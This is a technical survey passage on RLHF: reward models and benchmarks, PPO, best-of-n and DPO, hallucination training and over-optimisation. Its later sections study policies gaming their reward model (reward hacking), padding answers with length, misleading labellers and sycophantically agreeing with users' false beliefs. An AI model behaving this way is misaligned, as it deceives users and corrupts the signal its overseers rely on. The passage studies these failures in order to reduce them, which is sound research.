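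The researchers began with about a million pairs. People checked some of the labels, using search engines to verify facts and running any code. Language models labelled many more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. After each round, the researchers looked for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. They then processed the remaining millions of pairs automatically, using one reward model trained only on the human-checked labels and another trained on the larger set.

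The human work made a large difference. In a test on the first round, labels from language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Labels from people who saw just the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4, and labels from people with the full set of tools and guidelines raised it by 3.2. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set brought no improvement. Many of the public labels seem to have been wrong. When the researchers reversed the labels on pairs their filter had rejected, people agreed with the reversed label 92% of the time, and adding such pairs to the training data improved the model further.

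The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. It also matched human choices 81.2% of the time on the researchers' own test, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. These results suggest that a team repeating the method on a new task should pay for careful labeling before buying more labels.

### RewardBench 2

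Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 because leading models were close to the maximum score on the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good response higher than each of three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

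The table compares three leading models from the 2025 results: the scalar Skywork model; LMUnit, a language model trained as a judge; and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model given instructions for judging.

| Area | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | LMUnit (72B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
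| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

"Precise instructions" covers requests such as answering without the letter u. "Ties" covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "What is one colour of the rainbow?" A good reward model should score every correct answer to these questions above every incorrect one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another, such as red to green.

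Gemini does best in mathematics, where a model that can reason before it judges has an obvious advantage. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on another benchmark, JudgeBench, where OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, judged every coding pair correctly and their own 8-billion-parameter model judged 78.6% correctly. Their model did better on knowledge questions, scoring 76.6% to o3-mini's 67.5%. They also combined the verdicts of all the language models they had used for labelling. This beat their best reward model on the two benchmarks that test objective correctness but lost on the other five, most of which involve subjective preferences. A single score learned from comparisons seems to work best where quality is a matter of taste.

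Newer models score higher, but on an easier form of the test. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split each set of four responses into three pairs and found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 92% to 93% of the time. If errors were independent, a model that got 92% of pairs right would get all three pairs in a set right only 78% of the time. The same models scored 63% to 69% on a benchmark of ordinary human preferences. Labeler disagreement can't fully explain these lower scores, because Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model reached 77.3% on the same benchmark.

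### Whether accuracy predicts a better assistant

Developers want a reward model that produces a good policy, and its accuracy at choosing between existing responses is only a proxy for that. The proxy works well for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on sets of 16 answers and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it chose.

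The link between benchmark score and policy quality was much weaker in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies with 17 reward models and found that a very low benchmark score predicted a poor policy. But decent reward models, with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5, produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because their developers had built them from a different model than the policy, or trained them on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own model rather than download the finished reward model.

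Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy improved when trained with Qwen3-14B, but when trained with RRM-32B, its performance on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

The difference appeared in the critiques. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to use more bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

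Lai and colleagues found that a reward model's ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policy trained with it. When they counted a verdict as correct only if the reason was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. The exact values are uncertain because they come from a handful of reward models, including some they had trained to give sound reasons. The models' accuracy on one of the benchmarks also ranged only from about 73% to 76%, and differences that small could hardly have predicted much.

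Larger differences in benchmark scores do seem to matter. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with each of four reward models, whose benchmark averages ran from 69.1 to 85.8. For both policies, a higher-scoring reward model always gave better results on chat tests. With the lowest-scoring one, a Llama policy did slightly worse than it did after supervised fine-tuning.

Other attempts to find a benchmark that predicts results after training have had mixed success. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.37 between scores on their personalisation benchmark and the performance of policies trained with reinforcement learning. That was higher than for the two benchmarks they compared it with, but it is based on six reward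 models and could easily be due to chance.

One problem with accuracy is that it counts every mistake equally. Wrongly ranking two responses that the policy would almost never write does little harm, while a small but consistent bonus for flattery could affect every answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures that weight mistakes by the harm they do in training. These usually predict the policy's quality better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives all responses nearly the same score provides only a weak signal for reinforcement learning.

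## Optimising the assistant against the reward model

Developers train the policy to score highly on the reward model while staying close to the fine-tuned model. They limit the change because the reward model can score any response, but its scores are less reliable for text unlike the responses that people judged. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a policy trained only for a high score may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

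### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt x, training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the frozen reference model. The average covers every response y that the policy might write, each weighted by its probability under the policy. The KL divergence is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the same responses. It is 0 when the policy gives every response the same probability as the reference model, and positive otherwise. The weight β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of KL divergence.

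The best possible policy has an exact formula. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the objective is a sum over all responses:

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) × log (π(y) / [π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)])

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all responses. Call its actual total Z and divide by it:

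π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this definition, the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second reaches its maximum, zero, when the policy equals π*, so π* is the optimum. The probability π* gives each response is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses:

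| | Reference model | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Response B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Response C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | 0.50 | | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL divergence | 0 | | 0.30 | 1.06 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The three products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the probabilities in the table. Response C has the highest reward but is less likely than B because its initial probability was so low. Halving β squares the multipliers, which makes C the most likely response.

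The rescaling cancels any constant added to all three rewards, so it doesn't matter here that a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The result also depends heavily on the reference model. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, and one that the reference model produces once in a billion tries needs a reward about 20.7β higher than a common response's to become as likely.

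InstructGPT's β was 0.02, so a one-point lead in reward multiplied a response's odds by e⁵⁰. The penalty still mattered despite this large factor, because it applies to whole responses, whose probabilities are tiny. Over a 100-token answer, e⁵⁰ comes to a factor of about 1.65 per token.

### One update with PPO

The formula describes the best policy but gives no practical way to reach it, because Z is a sum over every possible response and nobody can set a language model's probabilities directly. Developers instead approach the optimum in small steps. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017.

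PPO is a policy-gradient method. As Lambert explains, such methods take the direction in which to change the parameters to make an action more likely, and multiply it by a number for how good the action was. A positive number makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. PPO needs four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value function, which is usually another large language model.

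In InstructGPT's training, an update began with the policy writing responses to a batch of 512 prompts. The software recorded the probability of each sampled token, and the reward model then scored each finished response.

PPO then applies the KL penalty to each token. The reference model calculates its own probability for each token in the response. The penalty for a token is β times the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. If the policy gave a token 50% and the reference model 25%, the penalty at β = 0.02 is 0.02 × 0.69, or about 0.014. If the policy gave a token a lower probability than the reference model did, the penalty is negative and acts as a small bonus. The token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. PPO adds the reward model's score at the last token.

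At each point in the response, the value function estimates how much reward is still to come. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the policy answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The estimate might be 0.8 up to "Sydney" and −0.4 after it, and the final score might be −0.5.

The algorithm uses these numbers to calculate each token's advantage, which is how much better or worse things went than expected. One way is to subtract the estimate before the token from the reward that actually followed. That gives "Sydney" an advantage of −1.3, but it gives the harmless words before it the same. Another way is to measure how much the estimate changed at each token. It fell by 1.2 at "Sydney" and stayed level elsewhere, so this method correctly identifies "Sydney" as the problem, provided that the value function is accurate. OpenAI used generalised advantage estimation, which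 blends the two.

Finally, the algorithm changes the policy. OpenAI split each batch into eight groups of 64 responses and adjusted the parameters after each group. By the eighth group, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, so PPO works with w, the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling. For each token, it tries to raise:

min (w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

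A is the advantage, and "clip" replaces any w outside the range with the nearest value inside it. OpenAI set ε to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, raising its probability to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further does not. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops helping at 8%. Taking the minimum allows later updates to correct mistakes. For example, if an earlier group has pushed a token with a positive advantage from 10% down to 7%, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the update can still raise the probability again.

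The algorithm also trains the value function to predict the rewards better. The policy then generates responses to the next batch of prompts. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses in 500 batches, with about eight responses per prompt.

Clipping discourages large changes to the policy within one batch, but it would do little to stop 500 small steps in the same direction. The KL penalty restrains this drift by penalising the policy's total distance from the reference model.

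This stage took much more computation than imitation. Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days to train with reinforcement learning and pre-training updates, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning (a petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Lambert notes that several later algorithms save memory by leaving out the value function, including GRPO, which is popular for reasoning tasks and scores each response relative to others to the same prompt.

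### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which gives the user the highest-scoring of n responses, improves answers without changing the policy at all.

In the example with three responses, when n = 4, C is chosen if it appears at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. B is chosen if it appears and C doesn't, which has a probability of 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴, or 53%. A is chosen only if all four responses are A, which happens 13% of the time. The average reward is 1.21 and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.52. No policy with that KL divergence could average more than about 1.26, so this simple method comes close to the optimum.

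Best-of-n sampling can't move very far from the reference model. When there are many possible responses and no ties, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and only 5.9 for 1,000. The computation grows in proportion to n, and the developer has to repeat it for every question a user asks. If the reference model writes a very good answer once in 1,000 tries, best-of-16 will usually miss it, whereas reinforcement learning can make such an answer common once it finds one.

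Developers can generate and score responses once, during training, and fine-tune the model on its own highest-scoring ones, a method known as rejection sampling. Lambert writes that DeepSeek did this late in R1's training and built a set of about 800,000 examples.

### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimum and solves it for the reward:

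r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Any policy is therefore the optimum for some reward function, and its probabilities reveal which one, apart from the term with Z. Nobody can calculate Z, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so Z cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss gives:

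loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

This loss contains only the probabilities of two existing texts under two models. Training can lower it directly, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the gap is 0 and DPO predicts a 50% chance for every choice. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The gap is then 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.14, and the prediction rises only to 53%. For the prediction to reach 75%, training has to multiply the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A small β therefore lets labelers' choices move the policy a long way, just as in the original objective.

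DPO is attractive because it is simpler than PPO. It needs two models in memory instead of four, and it doesn't generate responses during training. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, it also uses rejected responses.

Without a reward model, however, a developer can't use prompts that have no comparisons, like those in InstructGPT's last stage. Training also can't correct habits that the policy picks up along the way, because it uses only responses that were compared beforehand. One way to reduce this problem is to compare responses from the model about to be trained, as Tülu 3's developers did for part of their data.

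The loss also depends only on the difference between its two terms, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one drops faster. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has judged. With PPO, the policy might well generate some of those responses, and the reward model would score them.

Lambert thinks methods based on reinforcement learning keep winning in practice, although they need far more infrastructure than DPO. He admits the advantage is hard to quantify, but says the updates "generally help the model a lot".

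### What InstructGPT gained

The InstructGPT results in 2022 supported using this last stage. Labelers preferred the largest version's output to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the output of the smallest version, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

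Those figures combine the effects of all three stages. Comparing InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning better shows what reinforcement learning added. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to that model 73% of the time. But InstructGPT took more labeling effort because it also used the labelers' rankings, and they could have spent that time writing more demonstrations.

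InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only information from the prompt, 21% of its responses included something made up, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It could still accept a false premise. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain leave its altered state, before adding that there was no hard evidence for them.

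### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests also made the model worse at some other tasks. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax", and worried that people would avoid safer models if they were less capable. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public tests, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After PPO | After PPO with pre-training updates |
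|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

For the model in the last column, OpenAI also kept training the policy during PPO to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's pre-training data, using eight pre-training examples for every response. This adds a third term to the objective, γ times the average log-probability of that text, with γ set to 27.8. Most of the performance losses disappeared, and labelers liked the model about as much as the one trained without this term. OpenAI called this version InstructGPT.

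Ouyang and colleagues also tried a seemingly easier solution on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a stronger KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped a lot. One likely reason is that the penalty only measures change on the training prompts, which cover far fewer kinds of writing than the pre-training text. If few customers ask for translations, the policy can get worse at translating with little increase in the penalty.

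### The argument against imitation alone

If demonstrations can teach a model to answer, it isn't obvious why it also needs reinforcement learning. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, considered three reasons. The first is that imitation penalises a model for wording an answer differently from the demonstrator, even when its wording is just as good. Goldberg found this unconvincing, because imitation works well in practice. The second is that demonstrations only show a model what is right, while reinforcement learning also shows it which of its own attempts are wrong. This makes a big difference in learning theory, because a careless teacher can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples, unless the learner can ask questions.

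The third reason, which Goldberg took from a talk by Schulman and considered the most important, is that imitation teaches a model to make things up. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Schulman's example. A set of demonstrations contains the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and the correct answer, "Solo". If the model picked up this fact in pre-training, it learns to answer from what it has stored, but if it didn't, training still pushes it to produce the title. It might then memorise this one answer, which is harmless but not much use, or it might learn to produce a plausible title whenever it has none stored.

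Even careful people who write true demonstrations can teach the model to invent answers, because they don't know which facts it has. With reinforcement learning, the model gives its own answers. Invented ones are usually wrong and score badly, so over time the model should learn to rely on facts it has or admit that it doesn't know.

Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory, so it doesn't apply to summarising a text, where all the facts are in the prompt, or to writing a story. It does apply to training a small model on a stronger model's answers, which had become popular in early 2023. The small model would learn to answer when it lacks the facts, and to say "I don't know" when it has them but the stronger model doesn't.

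Schulman thought demonstrations could teach a model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning could teach it when to do so. But he said the reward models of the time rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right". They learned which of two answers people preferred, without a good measure of how much more correct the preferred answer was, and labelers often lacked the information to check a claim.

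### Testing the argument

A reader commented under Goldberg's essay that InstructGPT's results contradicted it. OpenAI had reported hallucination rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% for InstructGPT. The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT, possibly because it pools models of several sizes. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning cut hallucination sharply and reinforcement learning brought some of it back. However, the figures come from tasks where the prompt contains the facts, and Goldberg's argument doesn't cover such tasks.

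TruthfulQA, a test with questions that invite common misconceptions, is closer to what Goldberg had in mind. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time, compared with 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 69% for InstructGPT. About half of the fine-tuned model's answers were true, but many of those were uninformative. These results favour reinforcement learning, though its advantage was much smaller when the prompt told the models to decline unless they were certain. The test also does not isolate facts that were missing from pre-training.

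In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues did isolate them. They asked a base model from Google each question 170 times, with varying prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it had learned them, it did worse on other questions, in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on test questions that the base model had reliably answered was 96% at the best stopping point but 56% after 50 passes through the data. The best point usually came after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and stopping there avoided nearly all the harm. OpenAI made 16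 passes through the demonstrations for its main fine-tuned model but only 2 for the model it used to start InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) likewise describes models losing old facts quickly during fine-tuning and learning new ones slowly.

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts causes errors, but that doesn't prove Schulman's explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested it against the alternative that new facts interfere with similar ones already in the model. They fine-tuned a model on the locations of invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If Schulman were right that the model learns a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should do equal harm. But with a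 million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points for the realistic names and by no more than 4 for the codes. In a smaller experiment with four types of name, the model forgot more when its internal representations of the invented names were closer to those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the forgetting without reinforcement learning. They froze a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalised later versions for moving away from the copy's probabilities. The loss of accuracy on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. This is a KL penalty, much like the one in RLHF, so some of the benefit credited to reinforcement learning could come from the penalty that usually accompanies it.

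But these experiments count only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so they show why it forgets facts it knew, such as that Milan is in Italy. Schulman's argument also covers whether the model guesses or admits ignorance when asked questions it could never answer.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, measured this using trivia questions. A model fine-tuned on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar, as Schulman would predict. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model learned to give that answer to unfamiliar test questions too. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but attached to random questions, and didn't learn when to use them. Imitation can therefore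 teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it should, if developers first find out which questions are unfamiliar to it.

The same researchers showed that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to guess. They used PPO with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also earned −3, the model guessed, since any chance of being right gave guessing a higher expected reward. When "I don't know" earned 0, guessing had a higher expected reward only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

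*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the main options on the same models. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B, an already post-trained model, answered from memory.

| Further training | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| Imitating correct answers | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" where the model never succeeds | 34% | 20% | 47% |
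| RLHF | 58% | 21% | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning, +1 if correct and −1 otherwise | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, +1 if correct, 0 for "I don't know", −1 if wrong | 21% | 31% | 49% |

Plain imitation did by far the most damage, which supports the first half of Goldberg's argument. The second half, that reinforcement learning fixes the problem, holds only with a suitable reward. When the reward treated "I don't know" as a failure, the model stopped saying it altogether. A three-level reward, close to one Goldberg had suggested, cut wrong answers by more than half and kept almost all the correct ones. Imitation with "I don't know" labels also reduced wrong answers, but it lost many more correct ones. Reinforcement learning seems better at teaching a model *when* to abstain, because it scores the model's own answers and doesn't depend on a fixed list of what the model knows.

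Ordinary RLHF produced slightly more wrong answers than no further training. Lin, Gao and colleagues likewise found that standard post-training often leads to more false statements, and traced the problem to both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In RLHF, the reward for "I don't know" depends on how labelers rate it. If they prefer a confident answer they can't check, the policy learns to sound confident.

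## When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

The reward model's score is only an estimate of what developers want. Past some point, raising the score further stops improving the answers or starts making them worse. This is called over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Many researchers also call over-optimisation "reward hacking".

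The earlier example with three responses shows how this happens. The reference model wrote A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reward model scored them 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the scores for A and B are correct, but C's true quality is 0.

| | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | No KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
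| Average true quality | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0 |

A little optimisation helps, because the policy writes B more often. With further optimisation it shifts to C, and quality drops while the reward keeps rising. Checking the reward model on the reference model's responses might not reveal the problem, since reward and quality are positively correlated on those responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point with a bad answer that the starting model writes only 2% of the time.

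An answer can score higher without being better for several reasons. The reward model may mispredict the labelers' choices. It may also predict them correctly when the labelers are mistaken or biased. And people can honestly approve of an answer at first sight that doesn't serve them well later. Better predictions of people's choices would fix only the first of these problems.

### The gold reward model

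Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because they would have to rate many responses at many points during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

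The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. The researchers fitted a curve to the gold score for each method of optimisation, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the data, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α is the gain per unit of distance and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks.

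The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be a gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 samples. The gain would disappear at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples to reach. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently after its peak and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

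They attribute the curves to two kinds of error, one of which is random noise. If the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent error, picking the answers with the highest scores also favors answers whose errors raised their scores. When quality and error vary equally, only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. But if the noise is normally distributed, true quality would keep rising, so noise can't explain why it falls.

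Answer quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the responses in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond that of the answers it was trained on. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to errors of this kind, and found that β shrank as the proxy reward model got larger.

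More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons brought none. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its best gold score at nearly the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Because the gold model was right by definition, the experiment measured only the reward model's errors, not those of human labelers.

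### What later work confirmed and added

Over-optimisation also affects DPO, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation can begin before training has completed one pass through the preference data.

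Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best possible gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

They treat the quality of each response as an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of m draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and a KL divergence of K allows choosing the best of roughly e^K responses. The smaller of 2M and e^K limits the gain.

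Under this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit set by the data by only 41%. The formula also suggests that developers should let the policy move further only in proportion to log M, since moving less wastes some of the data and moving more risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, and about 95% to 96% after they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. But for the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well. They used only best-of-n and a reweighting of existing responses, so they haven't shown that the formula holds for a policy trained with reinforcement learning or for human labels.

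### Limiting the reward model's errors

The standard protection is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues left it out of most of their runs, but in those that included it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping training early would have. They warn that this result could depend on their settings, but if it holds generally, a penalty can keep a policy from moving too far but doesn't make the reward model more reliable, and developers still need another measure of quality to decide how strong the penalty should be.

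Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. Developers can use the average of their scores or, more cautiously, the lowest, so that a response needs a good score from every model. This helps against errors that only one model makes, but it can't remove errors that all the models share, such as those caused by a bias in comparisons they were all trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

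Fresh comparisons, like the weekly batches that Anthropic and Meta collected, correct the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues calculated that if k rounds, each with a new reward model, cover the same total distance d as a single round, the final gold score would be higher by βd log k. The largest possible gain grows in proportion to k, so four rounds could achieve four times as much as one.

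That calculation is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds, though they didn't test it. Fresh comparisons also don't remove the random noise in each round's reward model, and they repeat any bias the labelers have.

### Length

Long answers are a familiar result of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments they saw policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. A reward model can learn to favour length even from careful labellers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length helps predict which answer people choose, even if they choose it for the information. The policy can then raise its score by adding words that contain no information.

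*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which developers trained a reward model on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The policy trained to score well on it wrote longer answers of lower quality.

An obvious remedy is to penalise each extra word in the objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a correction of this kind. The correction changed how well the policy did at a given KL divergence, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Presumably the policy could still exploit other features that people tend to like. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on length, perhaps because it is a simple feature to learn.

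### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. The reward model may be reproducing its labelers' preferences accurately, in which case matching them more closely wouldn't reduce sycophancy.

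*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when optimisation makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time. If agreeing answers all score one point higher than corrections and the KL penalty's weight is 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, so it agrees 65% of the time. If corrections score one point higher instead, agreement drops to 3%.

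In practice, reward scores vary both among answers that agree with the user and among answers that correct them. Gentle optimisation makes the type with the higher average score more common. But under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can be enough to increase sycophancy, even if corrections score higher on average.

The difference in reward comes from the labelers' choices, but not by simple majority. The Bradley-Terry model uses the log odds of those choices, so a few comparisons in which nearly everyone prefers the correction can outweigh many with a slight preference for agreement.

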